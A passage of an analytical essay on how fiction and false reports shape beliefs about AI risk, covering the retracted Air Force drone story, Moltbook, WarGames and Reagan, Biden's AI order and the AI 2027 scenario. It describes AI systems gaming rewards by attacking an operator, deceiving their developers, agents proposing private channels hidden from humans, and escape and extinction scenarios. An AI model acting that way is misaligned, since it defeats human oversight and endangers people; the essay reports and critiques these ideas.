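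Psychologists had argued about the sleeper effect for decades when Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) combined the existing experiments. They found that people were more persuaded over time when both the message and the reason to discount it had made a strong first impression, and that the gain was larger when people learned the reason after the message. Comedy audiences usually learn the reason first. Someone watching *Saturday Night Live* knows it is a comedy show before the first line, so a large sleeper effect seems less likely there. The effect could be larger for someone who reads an alarming headline on a friend's page and only then notices that it comes from The Onion.

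It is also unclear what the delayed message would be. Maher and Rock use jokes to argue for positions that a student can remember, but Old Glory Insurance doesn't argue that robots are dangerous. A viewer who forgot that the commercial was a joke would be left with the claim that robots steal medicine, which nobody would believe. The Onion's story about Altman contains the more plausible claim that a chatbot could talk a lonely person into something terrible, so the Nabi experiment may be a better guide to that story than to the commercial.

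### Ridiculous or familiar

These findings fit two opposed predictions about extinction warnings. One is that jokes make the warnings sound ridiculous. Someone who has laughed at the robot insurance commercial might remember it when a researcher gives a warning on the news, and stop listening. Disarmament organisations feared something like this when they first declined to take up autonomous weapons. If this prediction is right, people should take a warning less seriously just after a joke, and years of jokes should have made the subject embarrassing to raise.

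The other prediction is that jokes keep the idea familiar and easy to discuss. One viewer in a Budapest interview study knew takeover plots mainly from internet jokes. A person who would feel foolish announcing that AI might kill everyone can joke about robot overlords and see how a friend reacts. Easily remembered jokes would also make the danger seem more likely, since people may not check whether the example they remember was a joke. Humorous advertisements for good causes involve a similar trade-off, because a joke can make the problem seem trivial, but people like funny advertisements and may be more willing to watch them.

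A television discussion in March 2014 gives some support to both. Reason (2014), an American libertarian magazine, advertised it by asking, "Do you, for one, welcome your new robot overlords?" The first guest was James Barrat, whose book *Our Final Invention* is about AI and the end of the human era. The joke helped to introduce a serious version of the extinction argument to viewers who might never have looked for it. But Barrat shared the programme with robot sand-fleas, a diagnostic robot, driverless cars and the hosts' favourite robots from film and television, so a viewer could reasonably have decided that his subject was fiction too.

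No published experiment appears to have tested either prediction with satire about AI, so the effect of such satire on belief in extinction risk hasn't been measured. Both predictions could be true, because a person can know an idea well and still find it silly.

Even if the jokes do keep an idea alive, it is mostly the idea of robots ruling people, which doesn't fit the extinction argument because rulers need living subjects. Brockman expects people to work in the sugar caves, and the panel on The Onion's programme is still on the air after the robots take over. A joke about extinction leaves no collaborator to laugh at, which may be why so few comedians have written one. The Onion's story about Altman comes closest, but even there ChatGPT promises him a world with nobody left to oppose him, which assumes that he survives.

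People also have to notice that a story is a joke before they can discount it. The Onion copies the form of a news report as exactly as it can, and the paper's name is often the clearest sign that the story is invented. Someone who sees only a screenshot of the text may have no reason to discount it.

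## Rogue-machine stories that passed as news: the Air Force drone and Moltbook

In June 2023 news sites in several countries reported that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. The simulation never took place, but nobody had meant the story as a joke. A senior officer had told it at a defence conference, and a professional society had published it.

### The colonel's drone

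The Royal Aeronautical Society held the conference in London on 23 and 24 May. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, warned in his talk against relying too much on AI. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) covered the talk for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", which alluded to *The Terminator* before any newspaper did.

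In their account, a drone in "one simulated test" had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, and it killed the operator because orders to hold fire kept it from earning them. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

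By 1 June the story was spreading widely. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, posted the passage that day and later added a correction. Vice logged its changes to the story. At 8.37 that evening it put quotation marks around "killed" and made clear that no real person had died. It added the Air Force's denial at 12.55 a.m. and, at 7.30 a.m., a statement from the society that Hamilton "misspoke" and that the drone came from a thought experiment devised outside the military.

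Headlines were slow to reflect the correction. The Irish Times (2023) ran a headline about a drone that had reportedly killed its operator in a test, although the article itself already included the denial. The trade site Defence Connect named the computer from the Terminator films in its headline, *Skynet goes rogue*. An Instagram video of 2 June, the day of the society's correction, told viewers that the drone "had a mind of its own". *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated the claim false three days later.

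The denial rests on the word of Hamilton and the Air Force. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* questioned whether press officers at headquarters would know about an obscure test at one base. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not check every simulation the Air Force had run or find out who had devised the thought experiment. But the only known source had withdrawn the claim, which left no evidence that the test had happened.

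### Points for the wrong thing

To illustrate the thought experiment with invented numbers, suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids four of the strikes. A drone that obeys scores 60. A drone that kills the operator and then destroys every site scores 100. If the trainers deduct *P* points for killing the operator, that drone scores 100 − *P*, so killing outscores obeying if *P* is below 40. With a penalty of 50, obeying scores higher than killing, but the drone can still score 100 by destroying the tower, which carries no penalty.

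The trainers wanted the drone to destroy only the sites that the operator approved, but they rewarded it for destroying any site. The drone is slightly misaligned and has no grudge against the operator, so it fits the extinction argument much better than Skynet does. Vice's comparison to Nick Bostrom's paperclip factory was better than the headlines' comparison to Skynet.

The story doesn't explain, though, why killing the operator would help the drone. If the drone needs a "yes" before each strike, a dead operator can't give it. The attack would help only if the drone could fire whenever nobody forbade it, or could override its own controls. The War Zone raised similar questions, asking whether the system could rewrite its own rules and why its designers had not simply blocked attacks on friendly forces, but it published the story before it had answers.

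A program that learns by trial and error could discover this trick only if its simulation contained an operator it could attack. Paul Scharre, the defence analyst who had criticised *Slaughterbots*, gave a more ordinary example in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* (2023). A program learning to play Tetris found that it could avoid losing by pausing the game just before the last brick fell. Scharre said such surprises usually come from a system that has taken its instructions literally or found a loophole in its rewards, and rarely from one that understands its situation and turns on its controller.

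Hamilton stood by the example after he withdrew the claim. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not have needed to run it to see that the outcome was "plausible". The story illustrates that a certain scoring rule rewards an attack on the operator, which anyone can check with arithmetic. When it was reported as news, it also claimed that Air Force engineers had written such a rule and that a program had found the flaw, which would have been evidence about what real military software can do. The correction removed that evidence but didn't affect the arithmetic. This is roughly Wei Dai's distinction between what fiction can prove and what it can bring to mind.

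Experts disagreed about how plausible the outcome was. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that it could not have happened as Hamilton described. He thought the retractions came quickly but "the damage was done", because people who distrusted the military decided it *could* have happened. Michael Horowitz, who had argued with Charli Carpenter about killer robots and by then ran a Pentagon policy office, said the episode should increase confidence because it showed that officers were thinking about safety in advance. Neither man had measured public reaction to the story.

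### A social network for machines

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. Humans could look but were not supposed to post. Within days the site claimed 1.5 million agents. They discussed their own consciousness and founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism.

Some posts looked like the start of a conspiracy. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* quotes an agent complaining that "the humans are screenshotting us" and describes others proposing a private language for agents. A few posts were openly hostile manifestos. Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla, shared a post requesting spaces where people could not watch, and called the site "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent". Elon Musk saw the site as the early stages of the singularity.

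Doubts appeared almost at once. According to Daily Dot, one user published screenshots showing that he had told his bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". Business Today (2026) reported *MIT Technology Review*'s finding that the post Karpathy had shared came from a person pretending to be a bot. Harlan Stewart traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts, or to posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Stewart works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction by AI, so he had no obvious motive to play the posts down. Critics of such warnings agreed with him about the posts, and the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 dismissed everything about the site as hype.

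### How much of it people wrote

Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, roughly 88 each. The site had also left its database open, so a person could post as any agent. These findings show only that people could have written the posts.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous agents from those prompted by people. Most agents on the site ran on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and decided each time whether to post. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, while one prompted by a person will post at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 11 and 0.5 hours give about 1.5. Li counted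 agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between. The 15.3% is probably too low. If an agent wakes on schedule and posts with probability *p* each time, its score is about √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the times it wakes therefore scores 0.71 and is not classed as autonomous, even though no human intervened. The method can also count human-directed agents as autonomous, because an agent can post on schedule about whatever its owner wrote into its instructions.

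Li's main check relied on a security shutdown of about 44 hours, after which agents needed new login details. The paper gives two contradictory accounts of which agents returned first. In one, human-operated agents did, because their owners were there to log them in again. In the other, agents running on a schedule did, because they needed no manual help. This contradiction weakens the check considerably.

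Li found hostility to humans in only 0.43% of posts before the shutdown, about one in 230, and in 0.06% afterwards. The first agent to post it scored 0.88, in the unclear middle range, so Li's case for a human origin depends on the steep fall. But posts about "my human" also fell nearly fourfold, which Li attributes to a disruption in the site's suggested topics. The end of a fad would also produce a fall.

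*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about the site as a whole. It estimated from posting patterns and profile disclosures that people steered only 15–20% of active posters to some degree. The study had first removed automated token spam, which made up 58% of the posts it collected, so it covered a different population. A security researcher quoted in The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* said human authorship was "close to impossible to measure". People wrote or directed some of the most famous posts, but nobody has a reliable figure for the share of plotting posts that they wrote or directed.

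The dispute is partly about what counts as human involvement. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes a Moltbook agent as closer to a "programmable persona" than an independent actor, because its owner writes the files that shape its opinions and manner. On that view, the owner is in some sense the author even of posts they didn't dictate. Fortune (2026) adds that these agents learned mostly from text written by people. That text includes many robot stories, so an agent could probably produce a manifesto without being prompted to rebel.

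Even a post that an agent wrote entirely by itself would not be a plot. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggests asking whether the agents' posts have real causes and effects, and setting aside whether the agents mean what they write. If an agent wrote about private channels and then set one up to avoid its owner, that would be worrying no matter who gave it the idea. A post that leads to nothing is much weaker evidence of danger.

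### An experiment with 170 people

Soon after Moltbook appeared, a preprint, *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media*, tested whether reading about such a site makes people more afraid of AI. The 170 participants, all in the United States, read a randomly assigned short article about either AI-only social media or human-centred uses of AI. They then reported how much they saw AI as an existential threat and how anxious they were about it in general.

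People who read about AI-only platforms saw AI as significantly more threatening, and the results for general anxiety were similar. Heavy users of AI tools accounted for most of the effect. Perhaps they could more easily imagine their own assistants talking about them without their knowledge, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

The abstract gives no effect sizes, but the sample size gives a rough idea of the smallest effect that could have been significant. With 85 people in each group, a simple comparison requires a difference of about

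1.96 × √(1/85 + 1/85) ≈ 0.30

standard deviations. The observed effect was therefore probably at least that large, which is modest but not trivial. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tend to reach significance when chance has exaggerated a result. The finding about heavy users rests on fewer people still, and the researchers could not randomly assign anyone to be a heavy user.

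The comparison article, about helpful, human-centred AI, may also have reassured its readers, so part of the gap could come from reduced fear in that group rather than increased fear in the other. A third group that read nothing about AI would have separated the two effects. Participants answered straight after reading, so their answers can't show whether the fear lasted a week, or whether learning that people had faked some of the posts would have removed it.

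### When a report fits the plot

Both episodes suggest that people check a report less carefully when it fits a plot they already know, and that corrections therefore arrive late. The drone story also supplied a motive, since the drone killed the operator because the operator was in its way, and Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive makes an event seem more likely. By 3 February *The Verge* was reporting that people were behind some Moltbook posts. Three days later, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) still appeared under a headline about agents that "plot to overthrow humans", although the article mentioned people posing as AI.

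There are other explanations for the drone story. Reporters had a named officer with the right job, quoted by a respected society, and they might have trusted him just as much about a dull subject. Timing also helped. Air Force Times (2023) noted that technology leaders had warned only days earlier that AI could wipe out humanity, and Scharre thought the same remarks would have interested only a few specialists a year before. The correction came nine days after the conference ended, but within about a day of the story going viral.

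The two stories are also a biased sample, because people remember them for having gone wrong. The sample leaves out robot stories that editors checked and dropped, and false reports about AI that spread without resembling a film. The experts who discussed the drone offered opinions, and neither Li's analysis nor the 170-person experiment tested whether people check a story less when it feels familiar.

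In a direct test, researchers would give journalists or readers one of two false reports from the same source, equally unlikely on technical grounds. One would describe a drone attacking its operator, and the other a drone failing in a way no film has made familiar. The researchers would record who looks for confirmation before sharing the report, then issue a correction and measure belief again a week later. They should also include true reports, because AI agents did reach outside systems without permission later in 2026, and a reader who had learned to dismiss every such story would have wrongly dismissed those.

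## WarGames, Mission: Impossible and AI 2027: stories that reached the White House

Some people believed that the invented events in the drone story and on Moltbook were real. Two American presidents and a vice-president have also read or watched stories about dangerous machines, but they knew the stories were invented. In each case, the man himself or an aide confirmed that he had read or watched the story. It is much harder to establish whether the stories changed what the government did.

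### Reagan and *WarGames*

*WarGames* opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983. In the film, a surprise drill reveals that many missile officers won't turn their launch keys, so the military hands the job to a computer. David Lightman, a teenager looking for unreleased video games, dials into it by accident and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer cannot tell the game from a real war. It shows the generals a false Soviet attack, and after Lightman stops playing, it keeps going and tries to work out the launch codes. Lightman and the computer's designer stop it by making it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* quotes the computer's conclusion about nuclear war: "The only winning move is not to play."

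The computer in *WarGames* is a better example of misalignment than Skynet because it acts without malice, pursuing the goal its makers gave it in a situation they hadn't foreseen. Much of the blame belongs to the officials who removed people from the missile silos.

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983. According to *Dark Territory*, by the journalist Fred Kaplan, he was still thinking about it the following Wednesday, when he met his advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss nuclear missiles and arms talks. He put down his notes, described the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told him the problem was much worse than he thought. On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145. It put the National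 Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of protecting American computer systems.

Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, says he relied on interviews with participants and documents from Reagan's presidential library. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, supports part of Kaplan's account. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, he says Reagan later brought the film up with members of Congress. Weinberg also denies that films shaped Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, which doesn't contradict Kaplan's claim about computer security.

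According to Kaplan, Reagan was asking whether someone could break into the military's most sensitive computers. The film also warned against giving a machine control of the missiles, and a general whom the screenwriters met during their research told them he liked its message about keeping humans involved. The published text of NSDD-145, which has at least one paragraph removed, covers foreign spies, terrorists and criminals getting into computers, but not machines that make decisions. So even if the film led directly to the directive, it did so through its story about hacking.

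### What else was behind the directive

Vessey could answer within a week because his staff passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA. Latham knew that American spies were breaking into Soviet communications, and some NSA analysts had already realised that the Soviets could do the same. The agency had set up a Computer Security Center before Reagan took office. The engineer Willis Ware had warned in a 1967 paper that anyone with the right skills could get into a shared computer network and roam through it.

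Ware also helped with the film. Its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, doubted that anyone could reach a military computer by telephone. Ware told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. Lasker's parents used to have the Reagans to dinner, and he arranged the Camp David screening by calling Nancy Reagan's office. Ware's warning reached the president through the film, sixteen years after he gave it.

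The government was also replacing an older policy, a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications known as PD-24, most of which NSDD-145 cancelled. A small group convened by a member of the National Security Council staff to rewrite PD-24 first met on 29 August 1983, according to a note dated 7 September that accompanies the CIA's copy of an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The NSA had prepared the draft, and its extension to computers was controversial.

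That first meeting came about twelve weeks after Reagan's question, which fits Kaplan's account but would also fit a routine revision of a six-year-old policy. A draft from before June 1983 that already covered computers would show that the change was coming anyway, and a memo linking the group to Reagan's question would largely confirm Kaplan's account. The CIA's papers contain neither, and they don't mention the film.

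Computer security was nearly left out of the directive. In CIA (1983), correspondence that continues into February 1984, an official recalls that the agency's deputy director had got a draft limited to communications. The official then reports that the NSA has written a new draft containing everything the CIA had opposed. (Censors blacked out the directive's name, but the description fits the rewriting of PD-24.) If Reagan's interest had been decisive, his officials would probably not still have been arguing eight months later about whether to include computers. The NSA had its own reason to want them included, since the directive gave it more power.

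A House subcommittee had also made recommendations on computer security in an April 1984 report. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony by Congress's auditors, found the directive in line with the main thrust of those recommendations. But Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that congressional committees watched clips from *WarGames* while they were considering the first federal laws against hacking. The subcommittee's recommendations may therefore not be independent evidence that the directive would have been issued without the film.

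The film probably drew Reagan's attention to a problem that some of his officials already wanted to tackle. It may have brought the directive forward or widened it, but nobody can say by how much. Kaplan's blunter claim that the film "directly influenced" policy is fair when applied to the question Reagan asked, but less certain for the directive he signed.

The policy didn't last in its original form. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to a spy agency overseeing civilian computers, and Congress passed his bill taking that power away. MEL Magazine seems to be wrong in saying that the committee the directive called for never formed. The Systems Security Steering Group issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* in the directive's series of policies in October 1986, so at least part of the structure the directive set up was working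 by then.

### Biden and the Entity

Forty years later, President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), also at Camp David. Its villain is a sentient AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes and manipulates digital information around the world. The Entity has no body, so it is closer to the AI described in arguments about extinction than the metal skeletons of *The Terminator* are.

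On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. That day, Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, quoted Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with Biden. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. Reed's wording implies that Biden was probably worried already.

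Reed and the reporters mentioned many other influences. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. His science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his cabinet. He also questioned technology executives. In June, a month before the film reached cinemas, he told civil society groups in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. Labour and civil rights groups were also pressing the White House about harms such as wrongful arrests based on facial recognition.

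Boak and O'Brien report that the fake images and sounds led Biden to give priority in the order to labelling AI-generated material, but they don't connect any part of the order to the film. The order also required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. Someone worried about the Entity would presumably approve of that requirement, but so would many people who had never heard of it.

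Other outlets soon exaggerated the anecdote. Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, and an entertainment site went further with the headline *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible—Dead Reckoning*. Both quoted the same sentence from Reed, which supports neither claim. The idea that a film villain frightened Biden made a much better story than his attendance at two meetings of his science council.

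### The extinction argument with dates

Unlike the films, *AI 2027*, published online in April 2025, was meant as a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the group that wrote it. He had published an earlier scenario in 2021 that anticipated chatbots and American controls on chip exports, which gave the new one unusual credibility.

The plot follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI systems to speed up its own research, with each system helping to build the next. Chinese spies steal one of them, and from then on, whenever someone proposes slowing down, others object that China will catch up. In autumn 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their best system has been deceiving them, and someone leaks a memo about it. A committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system.

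The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee carries on with superficial fixes. The system designs a successor that serves the system's goals instead of the company's, and politicians come to rely on the successor's advice. American and Chinese AIs negotiate what looks like a peace treaty, and robot factories spread with the approval of both governments. In 2030 the AI decides that people are in the way of further building. It releases biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then triggers them, and nearly everyone dies within hours. In the other ending, the committee pulls back and builds systems it can understand. People survive, but a handful of them control the most powerful technology in history.

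The ending that kills everyone has hardly any fighting. The danger grows through meetings, contracts and votes, and by the time the machine acts against people, nobody can resist. The story follows the extinction argument almost step by step, including the machine's indifferent motive. It also resembles *R.U.R.*, because the people in charge see warning signs and don't dare to stop. Critics who blame companies and governments would find many decisions to condemn in it, though they might object that the machine still does the killing.

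AI 2027 was still associated with films, even though it was presented as a forecast. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, began his conversation with Kokotajlo by asking, among other things, "When will Skynet be fully operational?", a reference to the AI in the *Terminator* films. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read the scenario. Many others know it from a video of about 35 minutes by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

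### What Vance said afterwards

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning Kokotajlo and AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

Some people who discussed the exchange thought the scenario had backfired, since Vance, its most powerful reader, seemed to have learned mainly that America was in a race. Others found it remarkable that a vice-president would treat a pause as conceivable at all. His answer isn't enough to settle the disagreement, because American politicians were talking about competition with China long before *AI 2027*, and he could have given the same reply without reading it.

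Vance's statements in September 2026, when several heads of AI companies were asking for regulation, don't show much influence either. On 14 September he told reporters that the requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He wanted to "regulate smartly" and stay ahead of China. In an interview with the *New York Post* that day, he said he saw no evidence for a *Terminator*-style ending and worried more about a gradual loss of privacy (Arvinte, 2026, *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”*). On the *All-In* podcast he told developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop" (The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation* has fuller remarks). At the end of the month he said that many Americans hear "AI" and think of Skynet, robots and stolen nuclear weapons,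 which was "just not gonna happen". IANS's *Vance warns AI firms against liability shield* reports that he preferred product liability law and existing agencies to a new regulator, because nobody regulates well in a panic.

Vance was rejecting a war that *AI 2027* doesn't contain. He may have chosen Skynet because he was describing what other people fear, so the choice doesn't prove that he had forgotten or misread the scenario. But a listener would think he had answered the extinction argument, when he had only responded to the plot of the film. His advice to stop also leaves out the fear of losing to China, which is why OpenBrain and its overseers keep going in the scenario. Vance himself gave competition with China as a reason for care about regulation.

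### Detail and false confidence

The main criticism of *AI 2027* is that its dates, names and charts make one path look far more certain than anyone could know it to be. Tversky and Kahneman's work with forecasters showed that adding detail makes a story seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Paul Scharre had made much the same complaint about the film *Slaughterbots*. Such detail may be more misleading in a forecast than in a film, because readers expect a forecaster to have checked how likely each step is.

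"AI 2027" didn't claim to know the year. Kokotajlo's median estimate had already moved to 2028 when it was published, and he and his co-writers offered prizes for rival scenarios. He told Lawfare that very few people were thinking about superintelligence through "actual concrete stories". Jasmine Sun, who interviewed him on her podcast, described the method as a tool for both truth-seeking and advocacy. Writing out each month forces a forecaster to say, for example, what a government would do after a leak, a question they could skip in a vaguer argument. But the two purposes can conflict, because a dozen dull scenarios would be better for truth-seeking than one gripping scenario, which is more likely to be read in the White House.

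Dated predictions also allow other people to check them. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and they judged that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The committee's decision comes about 30 months after publication. Stretching that period at the same rate gives

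30 / 0.65 ≈ 46 months

which would move the decision from October 2027 to early 2029. This is crude, because the scenario has progress accelerating as AI takes over the research, and a small early delay could grow or disappear.

The authors deserve credit for the grading, since few novelists or film-makers invite it. But they graded their own work, and they could grade only the early chapters, which cover better products, bigger data centres and more automated coding. The extinction ending depends on later steps, such as a system deceiving its makers and then winning the trust of governments. A forecast could be exactly right about 2025 and still be quite wrong about those steps.

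In 2026 the group published a sequel of sorts, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree in it to a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Having a second future to compare with the first should weaken readers' impression that only one is possible, though it doesn't make either more likely.

### Yudkowsky writes a story

Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in a 2007 essay that people treat fiction as evidence, but he later used a story himself. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, makes the extinction argument in expository prose, with a fictional scenario in the middle. An AI called Sable escapes from the company that built it and spreads a disease that leaves people dependent on its medical help. They give it more computing power in return. Once it no longer needs them, it covers the Earth with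 its machinery, and the waste heat kills whoever is left.

The last people in this story die as a side effect, much as the sea mink did, and again nobody loses a war. Yudkowsky and Soares say the details are not a prediction. They compare this to chess, where an amateur playing a champion can be confident of losing without being able to guess the moves. This partly answers Yudkowsky's old objection, because they ask readers to believe the ending but not the particular events leading to it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether readers separate the two, and a reader who finds the disease far-fetched may well reject the ending too.

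### Fiction and needless rules

One law-review article argues that decades of films about murderous machines have given the public a distorted view of AI, and that policymakers should allow for this distortion before they act. Its main concerns are pauses, legal moratoria and a new agency with the power to license advanced AI. People tend to prefer existing arrangements, so a pause might be hard to lift even after the reasons for it had gone. Licensing could also slow innovation and make a country less competitive.

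Its account of the costs is reasonable, but its argument is weak in linking films to public opinion and public opinion to excessive rules. When Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons, she found no clear sign that films had affected the general public's opinions. Neither *WarGames* nor *Dead Reckoning* was followed by a ban. NSDD-145 was about securing computers, and in his order Biden asked companies for test results but left them free to build. Neither policy proved hard to undo, since Congress cut back the first and President Donald Trump revoked the second in January 2025. The worry about pauses could still be right, because a moratorium written into law would be harder to reverse than an executive order. But the preference for existing arrangements also works against introducing rules where none exist.

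Films can also be used to play down danger, as when Vance used Skynet to argue for calm. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, find a similar tactic in the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which links people who favour caution with old tales like *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. An official who wants to do nothing can easily dismiss a danger if its scariest version is also its silliest.

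Oldenburg and Papyshev studied *sociotechnical imaginaries*, which are shared pictures of a desirable future that institutions adopt and act on. They compared Andreessen's manifesto with one text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms. They asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, how the text portrays technology, and how much choice people have left. They conclude that each camp's picture narrows the policies its members will consider: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favors central control, Andreessen wants no regulation, and some critics of present harms suspect that reform is futile.

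This study examines one text from each camp, so it covers what advocates write, not what officials do. Some of the work it reviews looks at government more directly. Bareis and Katzenbach read AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four presented AI as inevitable and disruptive but imagined different national futures. They argue that such promises can trap a government, because once it has spent money on them it is under pressure to deliver. Bakiner examined 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI law and found that different groups, and the lawmakers, had conflicting ideas of what AI was. These studies make it plausible that imagined futures guide policy, but documents alone can't show whether an imagined future led to a decision or justified one officials had already made.

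On a more favourable view, fiction can prompt officials to ask questions they would not otherwise have asked. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, described what he calls the WarGames Effect to MEL Magazine: scientists advise on films such as *Contagion* and *Deep Impact* partly to get a neglected danger taken seriously, and to show audiences that people could still prevent it. Bankston thinks this happened with Ware, whose warnings the Defense Department had ignored for years until Reagan watched *WarGames*.

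Reagan's case supports that view because he didn't treat *WarGames* as evidence. He asked a general whether it could happen, and Latham had seen enough real break-ins to answer. An official who asks the same question after reading *AI 2027* won't get an answer based on similar experience, because experts disagree and nobody has observed a superintelligent system.

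## What viewers take from the films: interviews in Budapest and two experiments

Most people who see a film about dangerous machines have to judge for themselves whether its plot is possible, and a multiple-choice survey can't show how they do it. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, report long interviews with 60 university students in Budapest. They wanted to separate what people can imagine from what they expect, since someone can picture a robot war in detail and still think it will never happen.

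The students were 19 to 23 years old and came from several universities. Vicsek and Pinter wanted lay opinions, so they left out anyone studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and anyone working in IT. They held 30 interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and another 30 with different students between October 2024 and February 2025. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

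Interviewers first asked students what came to mind about AI and robots. They then asked each student to describe a very good and a very bad long-term future, however unlikely, and separately what they thought would actually happen. They also asked directly about science fiction.

### Vivid disasters and vague improvements

When students tried to imagine a bad future, many thought first of *The Terminator*. Others named *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*. One man described running away while everything burned and people fought robots, and said the scene probably came from a film whose title he didn't know. He called this civil war the worst thing he could imagine, and thought robots might then rule as dictators while people survived in smaller communities.

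About a third of the students used a film as shorthand. One woman, asked about a bad distant future, said "Like the Matrix!" without explaining further. She could have meant the war between people and machines, the farming of human bodies, or the false world the film's humans live in.

One student feared that robots would do everything and leave people useless, sitting at home all day as in *WALL-E*, a 2008 animated film in which machines wait on humans who have forgotten how to look after themselves. This future is closer to that of the idle, childless humans in *R.U.R.* than to Skynet's war.

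The students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and general. They hoped that AI would cure diseases or take over dangerous work, but few could say what life would then be like. One said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country safer. Others described houses that obey spoken commands, or robots that cook and wash the dishes. Hardly anyone mentioned a film. The few who did named *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, though in *Elysium* the rich have abandoned a ruined Earth. Some students borrowed the peaceful opening scenes of films in which things later go wrong.

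Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the *AI futures imagination gap*, meaning that people can describe bad futures with AI far more easily and fully than good ones. They attribute it to a shortage of stories about good futures. Films have given people plots, turning points and familiar characters for imagining a disaster, but very little for imagining a good future. More than half of the students agreed that the bad future was easier to talk about, and one said that a world where everyone is happy has less drama. Some of those who found the good future easier may have been expressing a hope, as one said it was easier partly because he wanted it to happen.

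The gap is believable, but nobody knows how large it is. Vicsek and Pinter compared how vividly each student described the two futures, but they give no word counts or scores, and they don't report whether a second person judging the transcripts separately would have agreed. The interviews also don't show that films caused the gap. Good futures may be hard to describe whatever the subject, because they tend to consist of many small improvements, while a disaster is easier to tell as a story. Comparing AI with a technology that has inspired few films, such as better batteries, would help. If people found good futures just as hard to describe for that technology, films about robots could not be the main reason.

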